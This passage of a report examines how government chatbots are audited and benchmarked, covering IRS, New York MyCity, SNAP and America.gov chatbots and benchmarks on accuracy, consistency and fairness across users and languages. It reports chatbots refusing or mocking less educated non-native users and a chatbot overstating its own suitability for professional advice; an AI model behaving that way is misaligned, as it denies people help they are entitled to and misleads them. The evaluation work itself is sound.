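This kind of walkthrough suits a scripted chatbot, because inspectors can read each of its answers. Unlike the Canadian auditors, they don't have to worry about sampling error for the paths they follow. But the 14% counts every path equally, whether thousands of people take it every week or hardly anybody does, so it is not an error rate for users. A pass also doesn't show that an answer is legally right. The inspectors say that they assessed "the information provided to taxpayers", but they do not describe marking it against reference answers. The IRS tool that calls artificial teeth deductible has working links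 and a clear reply, so it might well pass such a check.

Users would notice most of the faults the inspectors reported. The harm comes afterwards, when a person who owes money gives up or misses a deadline while looking for help elsewhere.

The inspectors also typed 53 keywords into the chatbot's search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card" returned the opening menu, and some terms produced lines of programming code. The inspectors do not explain how they chose the terms, so the public's searches may fail at a different rate. Still, a chatbot that cannot handle "Debit Card" is unlikely to handle a misspelt description of one.

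The Spanish version had no search box, so its users could only choose from the menus. The inspectors objected on grounds of equal treatment. Spanish speakers were probably missing little in March 2025, since the English box failed on most of the terms. The IRS says it has since corrected the English responses and asked its supplier to add a search box to the Spanish version. If the English corrections worked, they widened the gap between the two versions, at least until the Spanish box is added.

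The inspectors checked whether the IRS would know if its chat services were failing. They found that the agency had no performance measures for them, yet officials credited the chatbots with reducing phone calls, and the agency made live chat permanent in June 2025. Users who had chatted only with the chatbot could answer two questions about whether the information had helped. The chatbot then told them, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." Officials admitted to the inspectors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

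Some of the statistics were impossible. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows three. IRS technicians thought employees might have been leaving finished chats open, which would have inflated the count. The agency limited staff to one chat at a time in April 2025, but reports from that autumn still showed some of them handling as many as 11. These figures cover the employees who take over from the chatbot, so they bear on the handoff but not on the chatbot's answers. For 2023 and 2024, the records contain 635,684 codes describing how chats ended, but only 613,056 chats. Taken at face value, 54% ended unresolved, including those where the user left before reaching anyone. A chat also counted as resolved if the employee only referred the person to another part of the IRS. The agency therefore cannot tell how often live chat fails the people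 who can't manage with the chatbot alone.

IRS managers agreed with all nine recommendations. They said they had already fixed the broken links, introduced proper performance reviews for live chat employees, and asked the supplier to let chatbot users leave written comments. On performance measures, they promised only to study the available data and then make recommendations. The inspectors do not report retesting the chatbot after the repairs.

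### The words that testers use

Neither published audit describes testing questions in the words that people with low literacy or limited English would use. The Canadian auditors did not publish their six questions. One of the American inspectors' terms, "Tax Pro Account", is the name of an IRS service for tax professionals.

The tests that Which? ran on GOV.UK Chat show how much wording can matter. When asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When asked about those rules directly, it gave the thresholds and dates in detail. It had the information both times but gave it only to users who already knew to ask. An auditor who writes questions from a list of rules will tend to ask about each rule directly, so the score will overstate how well the chatbot answers people who ask more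 general questions.

Any of these methods could easily miss the winter fuel error. A question test would catch it only if the auditor's question left out the pensioner's other income and the reference answer mentioned that income. A walkthrough could not cover a generative chatbot at all. The conversation would look like a success in the usage statistics, because the pensioner got a quick reply and had no reason to ask again.

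Other tax watchdogs have commented on chatbots. The US National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, warned people not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice, Thomson Reuters reported. In support, she cited a newspaper's test of two commercial tax chatbots, in which a tax professional reviewed the answers. In Canada, the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson wants the CRA to make better use of chatbots and ensure it uses AI equitably, according to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026).

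The Canadian auditors already had material for a better test. Their 153 recorded calls probably included about 30 general questions in callers' own words. The auditors could have removed personal details, typed these questions into Charlie, and marked its replies against the same reference answers they used for the agents. Spoken questions differ from typed ones, and 30 is still a small number, but this would at least have compared Charlie and the agents on the same questions from the same people.

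## Outside tests of benefits, city and federal chatbots

Anyone with a web browser can test a public chatbot, and journalists and academics often do so without asking the agency. They can't read the chatbot's instructions or other people's conversations, and they can't tell when staff have changed it. But they choose their own questions and can publish the answers without permission.

### New York's advice to landlords and employers

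New York City (2023) launched its MyCity chatbot that October as a pilot for business owners, promising "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The generative chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service. Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, asked it questions a small business owner might have. Their investigation, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), first came out in March 2024. It prompted Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, to run her own test, which produced the last two rows below.

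| Subject | The chatbot's reply | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants with rent vouchers | Landlords can refuse them | Illegal, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Cash | A restaurant can refuse it | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept cash |
| Tips | Employers can take a share | Illegal, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Work schedules | No rules on telling staff about changes | Rules exist |
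| Funeral prices | Funeral homes can conceal them | Federal rules forbid it |
| Locking out a tenant | Legal | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent levels | No limits | Limits apply to the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

The Section 8 vouchers in the first row are a federal subsidy that helps low-income tenants pay rent. Quartz pointed out that refusing such tenants has been illegal since 2008, according to the city's own website. The city had published the right answer, though perhaps not on the business pages that the chatbot searched.

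The reporters did not publish a full list of their questions or an accuracy rate. They did repeat the voucher question. The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but it gave the wrong answer to all ten staff members who separately asked the same thing. If the replies were independent, a chatbot that got this question wrong 74% of the time would give ten wrong answers in a row only about one time in twenty, so the true error rate for this question was probably higher than 74% when they asked it.

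A city spokesperson replied that the chatbot had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". That may well have been true, but a chatbot can answer thousands of questions correctly and still mislead nearly every landlord who asks about vouchers. The reporters could not tell how many landlords had asked, or whether any had acted on the reply. The best evidence that real users met such errors was a business owner's earlier complaint about inaccurate answers to Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade association for restaurants and bars.

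The harm formula set out earlier covers harm to people who use the chatbot, but most of the harm here falls on others. A landlord who turns away a voucher holder may lose nothing, while the tenant loses a home because of a chatbot reply they never saw. The landlord also has little reason to check an answer that suits them. A test that measures harm only to users would miss this, even though the people harmed are often poor.

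### What the city did next

At a panel that March, before the story appeared, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government", according to THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom that worked on the investigation. After the story appeared, Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said he had given the whole article to the team so it could fix the problems.

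The city also put a more prominent warning on the page, which told users not to treat replies as legal or professional advice and to check them against the links provided. But The Markup had found that the chatbot often gave no links. When a reporter asked whether the chatbot was suitable for professional business advice, it replied that it was. Someone who struggled to read the warning and asked the chatbot instead would have been misled.

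Readers then tried questions of their own. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and the chatbot replied with a flat "no". Reporters asked the same question twice, in the same words, and got two replies very different from his. They suspected that the city was changing the system, which is plausible, but outsiders can't distinguish a repair from ordinary variation between replies. A better answer to a published question wouldn't prove much either, since the developers could read the article. Testers need new questions about the same rules, such as whether a landlord may write "no vouchers" in an advertisement.

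The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. Refusing more questions prevents some wrong answers, which protects tenants but leaves business owners without help. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. A member of his transition team had seen the investigation and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving, so the outside test contributed to the closure, but only after 22 months and as part of a budget cut.

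### Chatbots on food assistance websites

Yonaira Rivera, Vivek Singh and the doctoral student MJ Salas, all at Rutgers University, covered many more chatbots in less depth. They used Google and a federal directory to find the websites for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, in all 50 states and six territories. They then checked each site by hand and recorded whether it had a chatbot and what the chatbot could do.

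The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites' Chatbot Services* (2024) gives the team's first results. Only 11 of the 56 sites (19.6%) had a chatbot. All 11 worked in English, and those in Florida, Kansas, Kentucky and Massachusetts also worked in Spanish. California and Texas, the states with the most Spanish speakers, had no chatbot. The true total may have been slightly above 11, because some chatbots sat behind obscure links and the team could have missed others.

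The researchers also tried out the chatbots. They grouped the problems as they found them, rather than starting from a fixed checklist, under visibility, language, privacy and the handling of nuance. Most of the chatbots could not handle nuance and instead gave a general message about SNAP with a link in English. Some could not distinguish a question about "when" from one about "how". One of the Spanish versions did not recognise the word "SNAP".

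The researchers judged the replies themselves, and their brief does not list the questions or give an error rate. The brief is good evidence that these failures happen, but weaker evidence of how common they are. Most of the failures, like the broken links in the IRS chatbot, are easy to notice.

Montana's chatbot was the only one that offered a preliminary check of whether a user qualified for SNAP. The researchers considered this a strength but did not report whether the check was accurate. A family wrongly told it didn't qualify might never apply, and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

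The full study, *Invisible Barriers*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the Association for Information Science and Technology* in October 2025 with the same counts. It treats the lack of chatbots as a gap in access to benefits. MyCity's errors make that argument only partly convincing, since a site without a chatbot at least can't give anyone false legal advice. The complaint about the gap between English and Spanish is stronger, because a state that offers a chatbot has already decided it is useful. The researchers plan to build a bilingual prototype for New Jersey, whose site had no chatbot.

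### America.gov in its first two days

Journalists began testing America.gov the day it launched. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and CBS News correspondent Céline Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and reported that it got some right and some wrong. She chose topics where a wrong answer could do serious harm and asked too few questions for a precise score, so her test is better suited to finding errors than to estimating how often users encounter them.

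Her test also raises the problem of what counts as the right answer. America.gov is advertised as answering only from official sources, and its health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On launch day, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". If an official health page is wrong, a chatbot that summarises it perfectly will pass a test marked against official pages but fail one marked by a doctor. Testers from outside the government are much more likely to notice such errors. The problem is smaller for benefits, because the agency's rules largely decide who gets what.

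Staff at the news site Axios unintentionally tested the chatbot's consistency. On 29 September it told them that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, contradicting President Trump. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that it refused to answer the same question at about 9:15 the next morning, on the grounds that it did not provide "political commentary". An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the answer. In Florida, two wordings of the question produced different responses. By the time the article came out that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz again.

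In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the newsletter writer Judd Legum (2026) concluded that somebody had censored the chatbot within hours of its launch. Officials may have done so, but Lotz collected several other explanations from technical experts. The system uses two models, Google's Gemini and Grok, which may treat the same question differently. Whether a borderline question counts as too political may vary by chance. America.gov also says that it may store some answers and reuse them for up to two hours. The Straits Times reported that on 30 September the chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation, which would be hard to explain if the aim were to stop it from embarrassing him.

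When a chatbot stores and reuses answers, a tester who asks the same question ten times in an hour may see one stored answer ten times and think it reliable. If MyCity had also reused its answers, its ten wrong replies about vouchers would count as only one failure. Everyone who asks a common question could also get the same bad answer until it expires.

Testers can rule out some of these explanations without inside access:

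1. Several people ask the same question in the same words at the same time, to see whether replies vary between users.
2. They repeat this at intervals of more than two hours, so that stored answers have expired.
3. They change the wording, one phrase at a time.

If every tester gets an answer in one round and a refusal in every later round, somebody has probably changed the system. Mixed replies in every round are more likely due to chance or the choice of model. The testers still can't see the chatbot's instructions, and Lotz got no immediate reply when she asked the responsible agency about them.

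These tests mostly concerned elections and contested health topics, so they provide little evidence on the benefits questions that matter most to people on low incomes. America.gov also lets users upload a letter from a federal agency as a PDF and ask about it, according to The News International. That could greatly help people who find official letters hard to read, but they could not easily check the explanation against the letter, so testers should try the feature with real letters about overpayments and missed deadlines. Testers have limited time before mistakes become more serious. At launch the chatbot could only give information, but the version due in early 2027 should let users complete applications and renewals, including enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

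### The complaint that testers ask hard questions

Organisations often respond to bad results by calling the questions unrepresentative. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), one company dismissed the test queries as "rare", and the search company DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism.

The complaint is fair if someone treats the share of failed questions as the error rate that users encounter. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a *BMJ Open* study that put ten questions in each of five medical categories to five general-purpose chatbots in February 2025 and found half the answers inaccurate and incomplete. Unlike the MyCity investigation, the study gives a true rate, but only for those questions and models, and developers have since replaced the models. Different questions could have produced a much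 higher or lower rate.

The complaint fails as a defence of MyCity. The Markup reported that the chatbot did not give the correct minimum wage, which is one of the simplest things employers ask about.

Hard questions may also be more common than they seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 uncommon circumstances, such as raising a grandchild or having a second job abroad, and that each applies to 1% of users. If they were independent, the share of users with at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A tester who left out every question that concerned only 1% of people would therefore miss questions that matter to about 40% of users. In reality such circumstances tend to cluster, so fewer people would have any, but those people would often have several at once. A standard answer is also most likely to be wrong for them.

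The best response to the complaint is to test common questions and difficult cases separately and report a score for each. Outside testers can write both sets, but they have to guess which questions are common, while agencies can look at what people have typed. New York said it reviewed MyCity's questions to improve the answers and otherwise deleted the data within 30 days. Staff could have counted how many people asked about vouchers before the data was deleted.

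## Benchmarks and the same question asked by different users

The reporters who tested MyCity could show that it gave illegal advice, but not how often. To measure that, testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a reference answer for each. Anyone can put the same questions to several chatbots, or to one chatbot before and after an update, and compare the scores. Testers can also keep a question the same and change who seems to be asking it, to find out whether some people get worse answers.

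### Building and marking a benchmark

The Open Data Institute (ODI) and its partners released CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions about UK public services, in February 2026. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* how they built it. They gave the text of each of 2,781 GOV.UK pages to a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and told it to invent members of the public, write questions those people might ask, and answer them using only that page. They based the style of the questions on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, because questions from language models tend to be stiff and full of keywords. Each invented person has an age group, an education level, a household income, a level of digital literacy and a home nation.

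This is an easy way to get thousands of questions, but the instructions limit what people in the benchmark can ask. The model had to write only questions about "definite information" and avoid words such as "may" and "might", which someone unsure whether they qualify for a benefit would naturally use.

Three people checked the same 100 question-and-answer pairs twice, and the team adjusted its instructions in response. Even if the final 100 had contained no mistakes, by the rule of three about 3% of the whole set, or some 660 answers, could still be wrong. In one of the three sample pairs the researchers print, the invented employer is under 18, and the muddled answer says a refund usually takes three weeks, "but" can take up to ten days with bank details.

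Other benchmarks use multiple choice. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) has more than 8,000 such questions generated from UK public health guidance, and another set has 770 questions about SNAP. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the right answer is among the options, and people don't usually give a government chatbot options to choose from. *Healthy LLMs?* therefore includes a second version in which models write their own answers and a language model marks them against the original passage.

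CitizenQuery-UK uses written answers throughout, and software marks them in four steps:

1. A small program decides whether the reply is a refusal. If so, the reply counts towards the refusal rate and gets no score.
2. A language model splits the reference answer into single facts and the reply into single claims.
3. The same model compares each claim with the reference facts and marks it as supported or unsupported.
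4. A formula turns the counts into a score between 0 and 1.

The formula, which researchers call F1@K, combines two fractions:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a reply contains claims that the reference answer doesn't support, and recall falls when it contains too few supported claims. But recall counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover. Suppose the reference answer to the pensioner's question has four facts: the charge depends on total taxable income, it applies above £35,000, a £33,000 pension is below that, and rent counts towards the total. A reply might state that the charge depends on taxable income, that it applies above £35,000, that £33,000 is below the threshold, and that the pension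 is £2,000 short of it. The reference answer supports all four claims, so precision and recall are both 1, even though the reply doesn't mention rent.

The published scores suggest that something like this happens. The reference answers average 499 characters, or about 80 words. Replies from Claude 4.5 Haiku made on average 16.6 more claims than the reference answer had facts, yet its median score was 0.92, which requires support for at least 86% of the claims. If a typical reference answer had ten facts, a typical reply would have made about 27 claims, and those ten facts would have supported 23 of them. Either many claims repeated each other or the marker, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, was lenient. The researchers checked 100 marking outputs and report strong agreement with human judgement, but give no figure for it.

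GOV.UK Chat's developers use a stricter standard. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government*, assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, so a reply that leaves out the rent should fail. By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. These figures are not comparable with F1@K scores, which give most of the marks to a reply that covers most of a question.

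### Long answers, short answers and refusals

Majithia and colleagues tested eleven models without access to a search engine. The scores therefore reflect what the models had learned in training, and a chatbot with retrieval could do much better. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four of OpenAI's ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. Average scores ranged from 0.745 for Kimi K2 to 0.873 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models.

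Every model's median score was higher than its average, which means most answers were good and a minority were very bad. OpenAI's o3 had the highest median, 0.96, but only the seventh-highest average. If 85% of a model's answers scored 0.95 and the rest scored zero, its average would be 0.81, almost the same as o3's. An agency that chose a model by its median score would pick o3 and might completely fail one user in seven.

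The Open Data Institute gives examples of very bad answers. GPT-OSS-20B's answer to one question was that someone caring for an orphaned child could get Guardian's Allowance only if they were the guardian of a child who had died. Llama 3.1 8B's answer to another was that a parent needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate. Anyone who knows the benefit would recognise the first answer as nonsense, but a bereaved relative with limited English might conclude that they didn't qualify.

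Models almost never refused. When they were given no examples to copy, their refusal rates ranged from zero to 1.4%. The program that detects refusals wrongly flags about one valid answer in 150, and only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly above that error rate. The program also counts a reply as a refusal if it points out a mistaken assumption in the question without answering it, though that may be the most helpful reply for a confused user.

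The researchers showed each model three sample questions with the kind of answer they wanted, then ran the test again. Six of the eleven models made fewer claims than before, and five of those six scored lower. The ODI's announcement reported that accuracy dropped when researchers forced models to be more concise, which overstates how strongly they intervened. In the table, extra claims are the average number of claims per reply minus the number of facts in the reference answer.

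| Model | Score without examples | Score with examples | Extra claims without examples | Extra claims with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.863 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.840 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.797 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.803 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.754 | 11.8 | 10.2 |

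Most of these changes are small. With 500 questions, ChatGPT 5.2's rise could easily be chance, and Llama 3.3 70B's fall may be too. The falls for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B are too large to be chance, but part of them may come from the scoring formula. A long reply can reach full recall by rewording the same fact several times, while a short reply has to include nearly every fact. The ODI's explanation is that models giving shorter answers rely less on government information. However, the marker saw only the 80-word reference answer, not the GOV.UK page, so a reply would lose marks for including a true condition from the page that the reference answer had left out.

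Long answers are also a burden for weak readers. If Claude's 16 extra claims filled ten sentences, the typical low-skilled non-native reader in the OECD's timings would need another 75 seconds to read them and might give up before reaching the condition that matters. Testers could set a length that suits the intended readers and check which conditions the answers still include, since a chatbot that is accurate in 200 words may be misleading in 50.

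### When the chatbot has to ask

In another of the ODI's examples, a small charity asked about its tax deadline. Qwen3-32B gave the standard Self Assessment date without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines both the return it must file and the deadline. CitizenQuery-UK could not have given the model credit for asking, because a question makes no claim for the marker to check. The reply would score nothing or count as a refusal.

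*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from the public directory behind Indiana's 211 service, a free helpline that refers people to food, housing and other local help. A language model plays someone who needs help, using a hidden profile with details such as where they live, when they are free and what documents they have. The model under test has to ask for these facts, search a database of 3,971 services and recommend the right one for each need, all within eight turns.

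Seven models each held the same 240 conversations. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, made the right referral in 67.5% of them. Models did worse at including everything the person had told them in the search. The best at this, GPT-5.4, did so in 38.75% of conversations. Models often found the right service anyway because the missing detail didn't matter. In a real directory with several similar services, leaving out a detail could send someone without identity documents to a food bank that requires them.

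In half of the conversations, nothing in the database matched the user's first request, and the user mentioned an acceptable alternative only if the model asked. Every model did worse in these conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.5% to 55.8%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 85% to 38.3%. A confident caller would probably suggest another day or town without prompting, but someone who finds the language hard may take the first "nothing available" as final.

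The simulated users also behaved in five different ways, with 48 conversations for each. The averages below cover all seven models.

| Simulated user's behaviour | Right referral, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers clearly | 75% | 56% to 85% |
| Sounds impatient | 73% | 56% to 81% |
| Asks for something the chatbot can't do | 62% | 48% to 73% |
| Rambles | 58% | 44% to 67% |
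| Contradicts themselves once | 26% | 10% to 50% |

Users' impatience hardly affected scores, but contradictions lowered them sharply, even though the simulated user would give the correct fact if the model asked. GPT-5.4 dropped from 81% with clear users to 19% with contradictory ones. The eight-turn limit may explain some of this. Six of the seven models averaged more than seven turns with contradictory users, so some conversations probably reached the limit before they were finished. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged only four turns with these users and had the best score, 50%. A real service could allow more than eight turns, although people may give up before then.

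The simulated contradictions were also crude, such as "Thursday morning works for me, but I cannot do Thursday morning." Someone with impaired memory is more likely to give one date at the start of a conversation and another five messages later, a contradiction that is harder to notice.

The database leaves out many of the services that would be hardest to match. Li and colleagues dropped 2,560 of the original 9,987 records because software could not reliably read their document requirements. On the other hand, the benchmark accepts only one service as correct for each need, even where another would have worked as well, so some failures might have been harmless. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated users can't represent people in crisis or those who need help in another language.

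### Answers that change from day to day

Most benchmark scores come from a single run, but a chatbot can give one user a wrong answer and another user the right answer to the same question a day later. Fact-checkers at Full Fact, a British charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on the project, came out in October 2026 and covers 22 questions, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on political questions.

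Many answers were reliable. Recurring mistakes included presenting old figures or policies as current and treating rules from one part of the UK as applying everywhere. Qwen3-32B, for example, offered a woman in Scotland the Sure Start grant, which isn't available there. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving coherent answers.

A set of 22 questions is too small to give an error rate for public services, but asking them every day finds faults that a single run would probably miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 5% of days, a tester who asks once has a 5% chance of noticing. A tester who asks daily for 70 days has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.95⁷⁰) of seeing at least one wrong answer, assuming each day is independent. A fault that lasts for a week and then disappears would be easier to miss.

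Reference answers also go out of date. Majithia and colleagues expect theirs to do so almost immediately, because GOV.UK changes constantly, and they plan regular updates. Without these updates, a chatbot that gave this April's benefit rate would lose marks because the reference answer still gave last year's.

### The same question from different people

CitizenQuery-UK pairs every question with an invented person, and the researchers' published instructions include that person's age, education, income and digital literacy so that the model can adapt its answer. *OpenGovCorpus*, by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the benchmark that included a grader that took the person into account. But the 2026 paper reports no results by type of person. Such results would also be hard to interpret, since the invented pensioners and students ask different questions.

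Asking the same questions for every group removes that problem, and it needs fewer questions. Suppose testers put 385 questions to a chatbot once for group A and once for group B. The chatbot answers 15 correctly only for group A and 3 correctly only for group B, and does equally well for both on the other 367. The gap is 12 questions, or 3.1 percentage points. Its margin of error depends mainly on the questions where the groups differ:

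margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 15, c = 3 and n = 385, the margin is about 2.1 points, so the gap is probably real. This margin is about half what it would be for two groups with separate questions.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models by placing a short biography before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied the person's education and country, and whether English was their first language. The questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. As a control, the models also answered the questions with no biography.

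| Model | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on SciQ | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Lower for less educated people and for non-native speakers | Slightly lower for less educated people, within chance | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus | Lower for both groups | Lower for both groups | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | Lower for both groups | Lower for less educated non-native speakers, on weak evidence | 1.95% | 1.83% |

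Accuracy fell most for people who were both less educated and non-native speakers. The TruthfulQA results are stronger evidence than the SciQ results, some of which are significant only at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce a result that significant in one comparison out of ten.

Accuracy here is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer. Some of Claude's drop came from refusing more often. GPT-4 hardly refused anyone, so its drop came from wrong answers, which are more dangerous than refusals for someone who can't check them.

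The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated people. The figure was below 1% for highly educated people and for the other two models. If the 43.74% share also applied to less educated non-native speakers, about 5 of every 100 replies to them would have been condescending refusals. Some refusals imitated broken English, and others told the person that a subject seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although Claude had answered the same question correctly for other people. Claude also refused to answer less educated people from Iran or Russia on some subjects that a health service has to deal with, including anatomy, drugs and women's health.

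Country alone made less difference. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Claude did worse for the Iranian users on both sets of questions, and better than its control for the Chinese users and the American man. When the researchers described the users as less educated, nationality and education together lowered accuracy for all three models, though not on every set of questions.

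Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The models may have picked up prejudice against non-native speakers from their training text. Developers also train models on people's ratings, and raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. The experiment did not test either explanation.

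Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version in March 2026, but they tested models from 2024, all of which developers have since replaced. An agency can therefore learn little from the refusal rates about a chatbot that opens this year. It can still reuse the method, replacing the science exams with its own questions about housing or tax. Asking 385 questions in five versions, four times each, would produce 7,700 replies, which software can collect easily. Marking written replies would take more work than marking multiple-choice ones.

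### The same answer for different people

The same chatbot reply can also be safe for some users and harmful for others. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) kept the question and answer fixed and changed only what the marker knew about the person. They put 48 health and personal finance questions, none containing personal details, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in each field had invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, taking account of debt, isolation, chronic illness and difficulty with technology, and the researchers chose 72 of these profiles.

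OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, both with and without seeing the user's profile. Without the profile, the average was about 5, which the scale labels "safe". With it, the same replies scored 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability. For people with medium vulnerability, the score stayed about the same on finance and fell to about 4 on health. For highly vulnerable people, it fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models in both fields.

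In the harm formula, this experiment measures the harm from acting on an answer. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The researchers did not formally check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and o3 might mark down any reply after reading about someone's debts and illness. One way to check would be to have a debt adviser write a reply for that client and see whether the score recovers.

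Testers of government chatbots could use the same approach and score replies more objectively, because the rules determine the right answer for each person. For the winter fuel question, they could write one profile with no income beyond the pension and others with enough income from rent or wages to owe the charge. The chatbot's flat "No" would pass only for the first profile, but a benchmark with one reference answer might give it full marks.

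Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study to test whether users could solve the problem by describing their circumstances. For each theme, they asked 100 regular chatbot users which of 14 facts about themselves they would probably mention, and asked ten professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. They then added one, three or five of these facts to each question. Neither the facts that users would volunteer nor those that professionals considered important fully closed the gap between the two sets of ratings. The Canada Revenue Agency's advice to write complete, specific questions is therefore unlikely to be enough. People who rarely use chatbots may also leave out more than the study's participants would.

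### Biographies and real messages

Few people state their education and home country before asking about housing benefit. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is unusual, and that the biographies they generated with language models may be exaggerated, because such models tend to caricature the people they imitate. Their results apply most directly to chatbots that already have information about the user, such as those that remember earlier conversations or run inside a signed-in government account. These chatbots could receive a user's nationality or schooling without the user mentioning it.

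On an anonymous service the model sees only the message, which may contain misspellings, grammar from another language, the wrong name for a benefit or a false assumption. Which? included a wrong allowance for ISAs, British tax-free savings accounts, in one of its test questions, and its *Can you trust AI?* lists mistakes about the allowance among the glaring errors it found. People who misunderstand a rule often include the mistake in their question, and a chatbot that accepts the mistake confirms it. The messages from HoosierHelp's rambling and contradictory simulated users are closer to real ones than a biography is, but a language model wrote them too. The sample questions that Majithia and colleagues print are based on Reddit posts, but all are in tidy, correctly spelt English.

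Testers who misspell words on purpose risk producing another caricature. They could collect real messages instead:

1. They read a situation aloud to people from the group, so that nobody can copy official wording, and ask each person to type what they would ask the chatbot.
2. An editor corrects the spelling and grammar of each message without adding any facts.
3. Testers put both versions to the chatbot several times and mark the replies against the same reference answer.
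4. They count the messages that got a right answer only after correction, and those that got one only before.

These counts are b and c in the formula above, so the test shows how much the wording itself disadvantages this group. If both versions fail, the problem is probably a missing fact. Tidying the wording would not reveal that the pensioner has a tenant. A good reply would either ask about other income or explain that it counts.

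## Comparing answers across languages

Many people would rather ask a chatbot questions in a language other than English. Most faults in the Spanish versions of the IRS and SNAP chatbots were visible, such as a missing search box. A generative chatbot can reply to almost anything in fluent Spanish, so its mistakes are harder to notice. Testers can find them by asking the same question in two languages and marking both replies against the same reference answer.

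### One reference answer for both languages

Knowles, Azadi and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada used this design to compare English and French in *Évaluer et atténuer les différences de performance des GML* (2026). They wrote 104 questions in English about Canadian rules on matters such as childhood vaccines, winter tyres and driving licences, and a native French speaker translated them. They then split each reference answer into facts that a marker could tick off. For example, the facts for when children in Ontario should get a particular combined vaccine are the ages 2, 4, 6 and 18 months. A reply counted as fully right if most markers found every fact in it and no errors.

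Three small models answered every question in both languages without retrieval, which gave 312 replies per language. Of these, 62 were fully right in English (20%) and 39 in French (12.5%), a gap of about 7 points. Replies that were both incomplete and wrong rose from 137 in English to 175 in French. The size of the gap is quite uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 6 points if the replies were independent, but more than half the questions concern Ontario's vaccine schedule, and many are rewordings of each other. The direction of the gap is more convincing, because French did not do better than English in any subject.

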